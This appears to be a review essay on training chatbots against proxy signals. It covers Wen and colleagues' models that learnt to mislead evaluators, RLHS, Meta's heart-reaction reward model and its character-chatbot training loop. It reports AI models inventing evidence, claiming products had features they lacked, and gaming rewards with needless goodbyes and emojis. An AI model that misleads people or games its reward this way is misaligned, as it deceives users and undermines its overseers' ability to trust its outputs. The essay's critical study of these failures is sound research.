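Approval rose in all three of Wen and colleagues' cases, but correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators judged correctness worse than chance. The models trained on reading tasks invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

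Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious faults in Wen and colleagues' training setup. In the reading task, the code cut off the stories so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. Because the reward models also never saw the story, the model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. Carroll is also an author of the simulated-user study, which had cited Wen and colleagues' human results as support.

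Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they reintroduced the missing-information faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model, or another of their changes, therefore also affected the results. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

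Wen and colleagues' results on the reading task are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training with well-informed judges. They still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained to persuade a judge who can't check the facts. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often can't check everything either. This defence is stronger for feedback from users than from paid annotators, since users often react before they can find out whether a reply was right.

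### Ratings before and after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined this timing problem. In its main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot can see every product's features. True utility is −1 if the shopper buys a product that lacks a required feature and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. If the product is suitable, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

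Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on the preferences of a larger one, which played a shopper. When the simulated shopper rated the service straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learnt to claim that products had features they lacked.

The alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by exaggerating, because that rating depends on what the shopper expects. Exaggerating does not change the simulated outcome of a purchase, so it gains the chatbot nothing, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong. With RLHS, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

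The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate satisfaction would have found no difference between the two models, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight model but had no detectable correlation with it for the other. The rating's validity therefore depended on which model people were rating, as the comparability assumption for surrogates would suggest.

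Of these experiments, this one shows the gap between approval and benefit most clearly, because it measured both in real people. However, the participants were shopping to assigned requirements, and the chatbot's answers were written in advance. The outcome was also easy to simulate, because a table listed each product's features. For the tenant's letter, a simulator would have to predict the landlord's response, and if it tended to favour certain kinds of letter, training could exploit that tendency.

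### Learning from users' corrections

Users also say what was wrong with a reply, which gives a model more to learn from than a thumbs-up. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27 per cent of user messages, users retried their request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25 per cent of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

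In the first method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote an unsatisfactory reply in light of the user's next message and was trained to prefer the rewrite. In the second, a reward model scored 64 candidate replies using a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. Ten people compared the trained models with the original on 50 turns each and preferred the trained models' replies 73 and 74 per cent of the time. Training with the first method on mathematical conversations in which simulated users pointed out errors also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

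These gains depended heavily on filtering. The first method improved the win rate in an automated evaluation by 23.4 points when reward models removed poor rewrites and low-quality data, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining users' corrections with a separate judgement of quality, which can itself be flawed.

Corrections may also be harder to game than ratings, because they can specify what a response lacks. If a user asks for statistics, flattery doesn't provide them. But Jin and colleagues evaluated personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, not manipulation or flattery. They trained on a fixed set of past conversations and expect larger gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its own users, which is how Williams and colleagues' models learnt to manipulate.

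## Meta's Love-reaction model as gate and reward

Most experiments that train dialogue models on signs of approval use simulated users or small groups of participants. Han and colleagues instead used live traffic from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. They checked their model for predicting heart reactions against past A/B tests, proposed it as a release gate, and then trained the chatbot to score highly on it.

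### Why Meta chose hearts

Users give a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, by pressing and holding a message. Han and colleagues wanted a signal from users because expert annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and may not share ordinary users' priorities. They also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, whether the user kept talking, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user came back the next day. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but it had to be frequent enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

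To check the link with long-term satisfaction, they used a logistic regression to relate new users' reactions on their first day to whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. The regression controlled for factors such as the number of prompts each user sent. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of heart reactions was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of retention (an odds ratio of 1.08). The ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 30 per cent of users would otherwise stay, 8 per cent higher odds would mean that 31.6 per cent do.

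Han and colleagues cite the higher ratio as a reason to prefer hearts to thumbs-up, but the comparison is shaky. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages get a heart, so ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. The ratios also don't reflect how much each signal varies between users, so thumbs-up could still be the better predictor of who stays. Finally, the correlation is at the level of individual users, and a general liking for chatbots could produce it by itself.

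### Predicting a heart

The prediction model, P[Love], is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each of its million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and a label for whether the user gave the reply a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10 per cent, which inflates the model's predictions. The baseline chatbot's replies to a fixed set of prompts scored 0.022 on average, about 22 times the real heart rate, so the score is useful for comparing replies but not as the probability of a heart.

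Each label comes from a separate conversation, but training a chatbot requires comparing several replies to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to make these comparisons from replies labelled separately. They took a public dataset of paired replies, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the better reply in a complete pair was only 3 per cent lower than that of a model trained on the pairs, so the format of the data is not a serious obstacle. However, the labels in that dataset came from people who were comparing replies, while a heart may be a response to the whole conversation.

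The researchers then tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. It scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85 per cent of the time. It may have partly been recognising the kind of conversation, since hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Its scores correlated at only 0.10 with reply length, so padding was not an easy way to raise them.

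Han and colleagues read messages that had received Love reactions and found encouraging replies, happy endings to conversations, and factual answers that seemed correct. P[Love] gave high scores to warmth and farewells but was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

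### A backtest on ten models

To work as a release gate, P[Love] must predict how a new chatbot will change the rate of heart reactions. Han and colleagues used it to score the replies of ten earlier candidate models to 10,000 real prompts. Each model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in that rate measured in its A/B test. Meta had not directly optimised any of these ten models for heart reactions.

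With only ten points, the true correlation could be quite different. A standard method converts the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes its sampling error roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(n − 3):

artanh(0.95) ± 1.96/√7 = 1.83 ± 0.74.

Converting back gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.80 to 0.99. This assumes the ten models are independent draws, which versions of one product probably aren't.

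If scores and changes in the rate of heart reactions are jointly normal with correlation r, the score would put two models in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 90 per cent for a correlation of 0.95, and between 80 and 95 per cent across the interval. So even as a predictor of hearts, the gate would misorder about one pair in ten, mostly pairs of similar models.

The backtest probably included some large differences between models. If the earlier A/B tests had a million prompts per version, like the later one, chance alone would give the measured changes a standard deviation of about 4.5 per cent. A correlation of 0.95 would then be likely only if the measured changes had a standard deviation of 14 per cent or more. Meta removed the numbers from the published graph, so outsiders can't check this or see how well the score separates models that are close together.

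Han and colleagues write at one point that checking P[Love] could block any release that would lower user satisfaction as measured by hearts, and that they could predict the effect of "an arbitrary new LLM". The ten models don't support a claim that broad, because none of them had been optimized for P[Love]. Elsewhere the researchers are more cautious, endorsing a gate based on the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety, because P[Love] mainly captures positive tone. This caution seems right, since a chatbot that invented housing law in a friendlier tone could pass a gate based on P[Love] alone. They also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict, so a developer can't simply build the same kind of gate for the outcome that hearts are supposed to represent.

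### Training the chatbot for hearts

The researchers next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three weighted a helpfulness reward model at 0.7 and a safety reward model at 0.3, both trained on annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Training used best-of-4 to pick the replies the chatbot learnt from, applied a KL penalty, and ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each.

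Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the results of this A/B test with offline measurements.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Real heart rate, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
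| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

P[Love] correctly ranked the three versions by how often users gave Love reactions. But a team that used it as the only release gate would have released the aggressive version, in which the researchers found clear reward hacking.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 points can be interpreted. By the formula for preference-based reward models, they mean that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52 per cent of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time. This assumes that the average gap is typical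 and that Meta didn't rescale the scores. If so, the moderate version lost very little helpfulness and the aggressive one lost a noticeable amount.

The researchers had generally found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, yet training for hearts made the chatbot less helpful. They attribute this to a fixed optimisation budget, in which more weight on one objective leaves less for the others. This is plausible, since P[Love] had 9 per cent of the total weight in the moderate version and 23 per cent in the aggressive one. Alternatively, training may have pushed replies past the point where a warmer reply also tends to be more helpful. A fourth version with the same extra weight on an unrelated objective would have helped to separate the two explanations.

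Reply length hardly changed, but the tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Among the ten most common uses, the rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In relationship support, the increase could be due to better support or merely a warmer tone, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Where the goodbyes came from

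The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and again after each further message. Both versions trained on P[Love] also ended their replies with follow-up questions about half as often as the baseline.

Han and colleagues traced the habit to the training data. Users often give a heart as a closing gesture, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler gets a good letter, thanks the chatbot, and puts a heart on its goodbye. The heart is then recorded as a label for the goodbye, even though the tenant gave it because of the letter.

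P[Love] learnt a real pattern from conversations like this. It gave higher scores to replies with a farewell, and training made such replies more common whether or not the user had finished. This is causal Goodhart, because a good conversation leads to both a farewell and a heart, but adding a farewell does not improve the conversation.

The way Meta combined the rewards may have made this easier. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score replies to the P[Love] prompts. A needless goodbye in those replies could score well without any direct penalty for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest optimising P[Love] subject to a high helpfulness score. They expect a goodbye to meet that condition when the user is ready to leave, but not in every message.

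The word "bye" can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would add about 1.3 per cent to the moderate version's heart rate and 2.1 per cent to the aggressive version's. The actual increases were 9.7 and 28 per cent, so most of the rise must have another source, perhaps the warmer tone. Filtering out the word would therefore remove the most obvious symptom but leave most of what training had changed.

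Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate of hearts, because Meta divided the number of hearts by the number of prompts. If a user gives one heart in a conversation, and the chatbot's tendency to end conversations early cuts it from ten messages to eight, the rate rises by 25 per cent. Han and colleagues report neither hearts per user nor messages per conversation, so it is unclear how much this contributed. Bing's queries-per-session metric had a similar weakness.

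### Testing hearts with hearts

The A/B test measured the same reaction that Meta had trained the chatbot to get. If users leave a heart because of a needless farewell, that registers as an improvement. The backtest has the same limit, since it compared predicted hearts with real ones. These results are good evidence that P[Love] can predict hearts and that training on it can increase them, but neither is evidence that the extra hearts came from better replies. Han and colleagues found the hack by reading replies and counting how often one word appeared.

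Ordinary product tests can have the same problem, as Bing's did. *Profit over Proxies* (2025) describes a hypothetical shop where a larger "Buy Now" button gets 10 per cent more clicks but could reduce the average order value enough to cancel the gain. More data on clicks would not reveal this.

Meta's second measure, the helpfulness score, fell as hearts rose. Retention would have been a more direct test, because Meta chose hearts partly for their correlation with it. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for either version trained on P[Love] and leave long-term measures such as retention and trust to future work. They suspect that the hacking may increase short-term approval but reduce long-term engagement.

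The regression predicts almost no benefit to retention. A 28 per cent rise from a rate of 0.1 per cent is only 0.028 percentage points, which would keep at most about 5 more users in every 100,000, even if hearts caused retention at the rate the regression implies. A test would need over a billion users in each group to detect that gain reliably. The link between hearts and retention is therefore a weak argument for training on hearts, even if the odds ratio makes it look strong. A retention test would still be worth running, because needless goodbyes could drive away far more than 5 users in 100,000.

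*PROXIMA* (2026) proposes looking for groups of users in which the proxy gives the wrong signal about the real outcome, even if the two agree overall. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, but they did this only for hearts. To apply the method to relationship support, for example, Meta would also need to know whether users in those conversations came back or found the advice useful.

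### How the moderate version compares

Han and colleagues mark the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because they did not see it say goodbye over and over. But "bye" had nearly tripled in its replies, and it too asked about half as many follow-up questions. It had 35 per cent of the aggressive version's gain in hearts but 62 per cent of the aggressive version's rise in "bye", so its use of "bye" rose more for each extra heart. Some of the extra goodbyes may have suited the conversation, but by these figures the two versions differ only in how much they hacked the reward.

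The moderate version's gain in hearts is also less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase of about 0.7 to 19 per cent, compared with 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive version. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned versions to users, not to individual prompts.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a correction for the simple case in which every user sends *m* prompts. The variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of

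1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. The moderate result loses significance if this factor exceeds about 1.18. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 is enough. The aggressive result survives up to a factor of about 9.

A correlation above 0.02 is quite likely if a few people give most of the hearts. Suppose that 1 per cent of users give hearts to a tenth of the replies they receive and nobody else gives any. The overall rate is then 0.1 per cent, as at Meta, and the correlation is about 0.10. With ten prompts per user, the variance nearly doubles and the moderate version's p-value rises from 0.034 to about 0.12. The aggressive version's gain remains highly significant.

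Real users send very different numbers of prompts, so Deng and colleagues consider the simple formula to have limited practical use and recommend a more general method. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) measured how misleading the independence assumption can be at Facebook. They randomly split users into groups that had been treated identically and compared how often each group clicked on search results. With two weeks of data, an analysis that treated all observations as independent found a significant difference nearly half the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent. The error could be larger or smaller for hearts, but Meta could have avoided it by analysing the results by user.

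### The case for a small weight

Han and colleagues argue that the moderate version balances hearts and helpfulness well. They think some trade-off is unavoidable, because any weight on hearts takes effort away from other objectives. In their experience, trying several weights and keeping one that causes no obvious problems limits over-optimisation well enough. They don't claim to have solved reward hacking, and they call for better reward models and firmer constraints during training.

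This compromise has some merit. Annotators' judgements are proxies too, and a chatbot trained only on them may be colder or more tedious than its users would like. The moderate version lost little helpfulness, and the theory of over-optimisation also predicts that optimising lightly for a useful but imperfect score can help. If hearts mostly reflect tone, giving them a small weight may be a reasonable way to improve it.

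But choosing the weight this way works only if someone can recognise the hack. A gradual loss of follow-up questions is harder to notice than repeated goodbyes, and Han and colleagues judged the moderate version acceptable despite this loss. A weight that is safe in one training run may also be too high after several, if each new chatbot starts from the last one and new Love reactions reward its habits. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later work on character chatbots, judging models of user reactions unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning.

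Han and colleagues also report no separate score for factual accuracy in their comparison of the three versions, although it is one of the checks they recommend for a gate. They measured helpfulness, safety violations and false refusals. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, so if training had made the chatbot more confidently wrong, neither the P[Love] score nor the rate of Love reactions would necessarily have fallen.

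## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta trained its general chatbot on hearts only once, but it repeatedly trained and tested its character chatbots over 15 months, from January 2024 to April 2025. These chatbots play personas on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe the work in *CharacterFlywheel*, the longest public record of training a chat product against proxies. The paper covers 15 versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. For those eight, it reports both the reward models' scores and the A/B test results, so readers can compare the two.

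### The training loop

The team wanted to increase engagement, but it takes days to measure and can't be attributed to any single reply. Annotators therefore chose between pairs of replies from internal and real users' conversations, mainly by how engaging they were. The team trained reward models on these choices, including a pointwise model that scores one reply at a time and a pairwise model that compares two.

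To build a new version, the team generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward if it passed a threshold. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these replies and other data, made small fixes for safety and style, and then used reinforcement learning against the reward models. Before release, they checked the new version using standard benchmarks, human comparisons, and its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred its reply to the previous version's. They then ran a week-long A/B test, usually with 10 per cent of traffic in each arm. Conversations with the new version supplied data for the next one.

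Annotators also marked, and sometimes corrected, replies that broke a character's instructions. The share of such replies fell from 26.6 per cent in the second version to 5.8 per cent in the eighth, so training for engagement didn't make the characters worse at following their instructions.

### Breadth and depth of engagement

The A/B tests used two online metrics:

breadth = average over users of (days active / days in the test)

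depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

Total engagement appears to be the number of messages sent. Someone who chats on two days of a seven-day test counts as 2/7 in the breadth average, however many messages they send.

Depth is harder to interpret, because a new version can change which users are counted. Suppose 50 of 100 users send 20 messages each. If a new version leads five more people to send two messages each and the original 50 send as many as before, depth falls by 8 per cent although nobody has sent fewer messages. The two metrics therefore need to be read together. Nie and colleagues calculated their uncertainty from totals per user, so they did not treat every prompt as independent, whereas the P[Love] test did.

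The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch, with approximate 95 per cent intervals. The two win rates come from pointwise reward models, one trained on users' conversations and the other on internal ones.

| Version | Win rate, user data | Win rate, internal data | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
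| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements, including V8, whose changes in breadth and depth are both indistinguishable from zero. The other six each had a significant gain on at least one metric, and the gains of V11 and V14 are far too large to be due to chance.

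Better replies may not explain all of these gains. V9 introduced image generation on request, which Nie and colleagues credit with a 1.7 per cent rise in breadth over text-only versions. That rise is as large as V9's whole gain. V10 began offering images unprompted, which they call the main cause of its gain. The evidence that training against reward models raised engagement therefore comes mostly from V11, V13 and V14.

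A week is also too short to tell whether people kept chatting more or were just curious about a new version. If every measured change had lasted, breadth would have risen by about 21 per cent over the eight versions and depth by about 74 per cent. Meta could have checked whether the changes lasted by keeping a random group of users on an old version throughout, but Nie and colleagues report no such comparison. They report strong growth in total engagement but acknowledge that model updates were not its only cause. Engagement is also a proxy, and none of the tests measured whether the extra conversation benefited users.

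### V12 and the limit on win rates

V12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate under the reward model trained on user data, but breadth did not change and depth fell. The fall was barely significant, so the evidence that V12 did harm is weaker than the evidence that it brought no improvement. Across the other seven versions, the user-data win rate and the change in breadth correlate at 0.85, although with so few versions the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.98. Including V12 lowers the correlation to 0.50.

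Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model and failed to generalise to a wider range. This can't be the whole explanation, because the A/B test also used real users, and a model that was merely too specialised for their conversations should have done well. More likely, reinforcement learning trained V12 to give replies that the reward model overrated.

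The reward model trained on internal data preferred V12's replies only 43.7 per cent of the time, which was a sign of a problem. A pairwise model trained on user data missed it, preferring V12 66.8 per cent of the time. The useful check therefore came from different training data, while a different type of model trained on similar data shared the error. This single case is consistent with the concern that reward models in an ensemble share weaknesses.

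After V12, the team began treating a large gap between the user-data and internal-data win rates as a sign of overfitting, and trying to keep win rates below 65 per cent, ideally near 60. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within these limits and that engagement recovered.

Nie and colleagues' own figures don't support the 65 per cent limit very well. V14 had the largest gain in breadth of all eight versions, followed by V11, and their user-data win rates were 68.1 and 66.5 per cent. Applied strictly to that win rate, the limit would have blocked both of them as well as V12, the one failure. A limit of 70 per cent, which they mention elsewhere, would have blocked only V12, but with a single failure as evidence, any limit between 68.1 and 70.7 per cent fits equally well.

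A win rate is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. If a system picked the higher-scoring of two replies from the old version (best-of-2), it would beat a third reply from that version two thirds of the time, because each of the three is equally likely to score highest. A limit of 65 per cent therefore allows slightly less improvement in score than best-of-2, which is very light selection. Reinforcement learning can reach the same win rate in many ways, such as by adding one small, high-scoring habit to every reply. The limit also does not restrict total drift, because each version is compared with the previous one. If eight successive versions each had a win rate of 60 per cent over the one before, the usual formula for preference-based reward models implies that the eighth would have a win rate of 96 per cent over the starting version.

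The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14, and less than 6 for the rest. A marketing study gives a similar reason to prefer a second reward model to a fixed limit. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly refined promotional emails against one reward model and checked them with another, trained on separate data:

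| Gain in score according to | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used for refinement | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| The separate model | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

In the second round, the first model's scores rose slightly, but the separate model's scores lost more than a third of their earlier gain. A limit on the first model's score would have had to be set between 0.317 and 0.330 to stop the process in time.

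### Four biases in users' signals

Nie and colleagues also tested models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictors correlated highly with the preference reward model and gave similar win rates between versions. The team still decided not to use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because it had found four biases.

Users tend to delay their feedback, skipping the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and giving it to the final answer. If the chatbot asks a tenant how long the boiler has been broken before drafting a letter, only the letter gets the thumbs-up, even if the question made it better. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

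*Ending bias.* Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learnt to score pleasantries highly. P[Love] had learnt to score goodbyes highly in the same way.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model that predicts these reactions can therefore be accurate by recognising the type of conversation, without evaluating the reply.

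The user's mood or satisfaction in earlier messages confounded the predictors, which gave it too much weight. A happy user is more likely to react well to whatever comes next.

The biases from delayed feedback and from endings are more dangerous in training than the other two, because they favour one reply over another in the same conversation. The other two may largely cancel out, because Meta's reinforcement learning method, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reply's score with the average for other replies to the same prompt. If the predictor adds 0.2 to every reply's score in a romantic conversation, the comparison removes the 0.2. The bonus matters only if a reply can earn it, for instance by turning an ordinary conversation romantic. But the other two biases still make the predictor look better in offline tests than it is at comparing replies.

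The preference reward model had a similar problem. When the team chose training prompts with low average scores, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have, because longer conversations scored lower regardless of the quality of the replies. The team then switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score.

### Ranking instead of reward

The team kept the thumbs-up and continue-chat predictors as extra scores for ranking candidate replies before fine-tuning. Ranking limits the damage because, as in best-of-n, the system can only choose among the few replies that an existing model has written. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make a rare behavior constant. The ranking also still uses the preference reward model, so a high predicted thumbs-up is not enough on its own to get a flattering farewell selected.

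Nie and colleagues say this approach prevents over-optimisation by keeping win rates below 70 per cent. They base the decision on a small study and on V12's failure, and they report no A/B test of the same predictors used both ways. The biases can also build up slowly, because the selected replies become training data and later versions imitate their style when writing new candidates.

The predictors' high correlation with the preference model was a weak reason to trust them, because agreement between two proxies adds little evidence about engagement if both have the same errors. The predictors' scores trended upwards from V7 to V12, so they seem to have given no warning about V12.

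### Emojis that the reward model never saw

To stop superficial habits from spreading, the team tracked features such as length, lists, emojis and stock phrases in the training data and the chatbot's replies. "OMG" appeared in about 4 per cent of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3 per cent each. Removing or reducing such phrases in the fine-tuning data and training prompts cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60 per cent.

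Correcting the reward alone did not stop emoji use from increasing. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history, because the chatbot imitates the style of earlier messages and training can strengthen the imitation.

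Another possible explanation is that the reward model favours an excited tone and the chatbot tends to use emojis when it writes excitedly, so training for the tone also brings more emojis. The team could have separated the two explanations by repeating the run with no emojis in the prompts, but they report only that they began cleaning the prompts afterwards. Under either explanation, hiding a feature from the reward model does not keep it out of the replies.

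*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread into text that a reward model never scored. The researchers trained a model to write stories, using a reward model that read only the finished story. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic". The share of the model's private reasoning that named the online forum behind the prompts also rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

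### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Meta collected annotators' comparisons in batches and trained each new reward model on all the data so far. Nie and colleagues tested these models on old and new batches. In the interactive data, annotators talked to the chatbots and chose between replies at each turn, while the static data used fixed conversations. The table gives the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotators, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

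| Latest training data | Static: latest batch | Static: next batch | Interactive: latest batch | Interactive: next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

A reward model did little better than chance on interactive conversations only about a month newer than its training data. Adding the new batch to the training data restored its accuracy without reducing it on older batches.

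The loss came at once. The September model scored 57.2, 55.8 and 57.5 per cent on the next three static batches, so it was no worse after three months than after one. It seems to have learnt a lot that applied only to its training batches. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out examples from those same batches will therefore overestimate its accuracy on the next chatbot.

Disagreement among annotators accounts for some of the low scores. In a separate experiment, three people judged each pair. Training raised a pointwise model's accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 per cent when measured against one person's judgement chosen at random, but from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent on the pairs where all three agreed. Win rates can remain useful even when accuracy on single pairs is poor, because random errors average out over thousands of prompts, although systematic errors, such as a preference for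 a particular style, do not.

One reason for the loss is that the chatbot changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses over-optimisation as a shift between the replies a reward model was trained on and those the trained chatbot writes. With a fixed reward model, standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The paper proposes retraining the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to replies the current policy is likely to write. Meta collected new data instead. In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's traffic gave 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth than using prompts from earlier versions.

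People's preferences can change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on individual participants' answers to moral questions. In three of the four settings tested, the models made more errors on some participants' later answers. A new batch of comparisons can reflect both kinds of change, and Meta's accuracy figures don't separate them.

### What repeated retraining can fix

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied such a loop in the laboratory, using judgements from a gold model. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons, retrained a small reward model and optimised a policy against it. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted that gains would grow with the number of rounds, though they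 expected this relationship to fail eventually.

The most robust design pooled the data from all rounds and restarted each policy from the original model. Policies that continued from the previous round's model often failed to recover after over-optimising. Meta's loop resembles the robust design because its reward models are trained on all past comparisons and its training starts from Llama 3.1. But tendencies can still pass from one version to the next through the selected replies in the fine-tuning data.

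Retraining can also replace old exploits with new ones. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate test of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. They then listed the habits the reward model had encouraged, such as asking several questions in one reply, built about 15,000 comparisons that marked those habits as worse, and retrained the reward model with them. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When they trained a new policy against it, quality again rose and then fell, and most of the new policy's habits were different from the first's.

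Looking for exploits during training worked better. Every five steps, a second language model, GLM 5.2, read a sample of replies and wrote penalties for habits that the reward seemed to encourage. With these penalties, the counselling score ended at 3.80. GLM 5.2 also graded the test, which could have favoured this method, but a different judge, Kimi K3, ranked the two policies the same way. Meta tracks emojis and stock phrases for the same purpose, though staff have to decide which features to count.

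### Gaps in Meta's account

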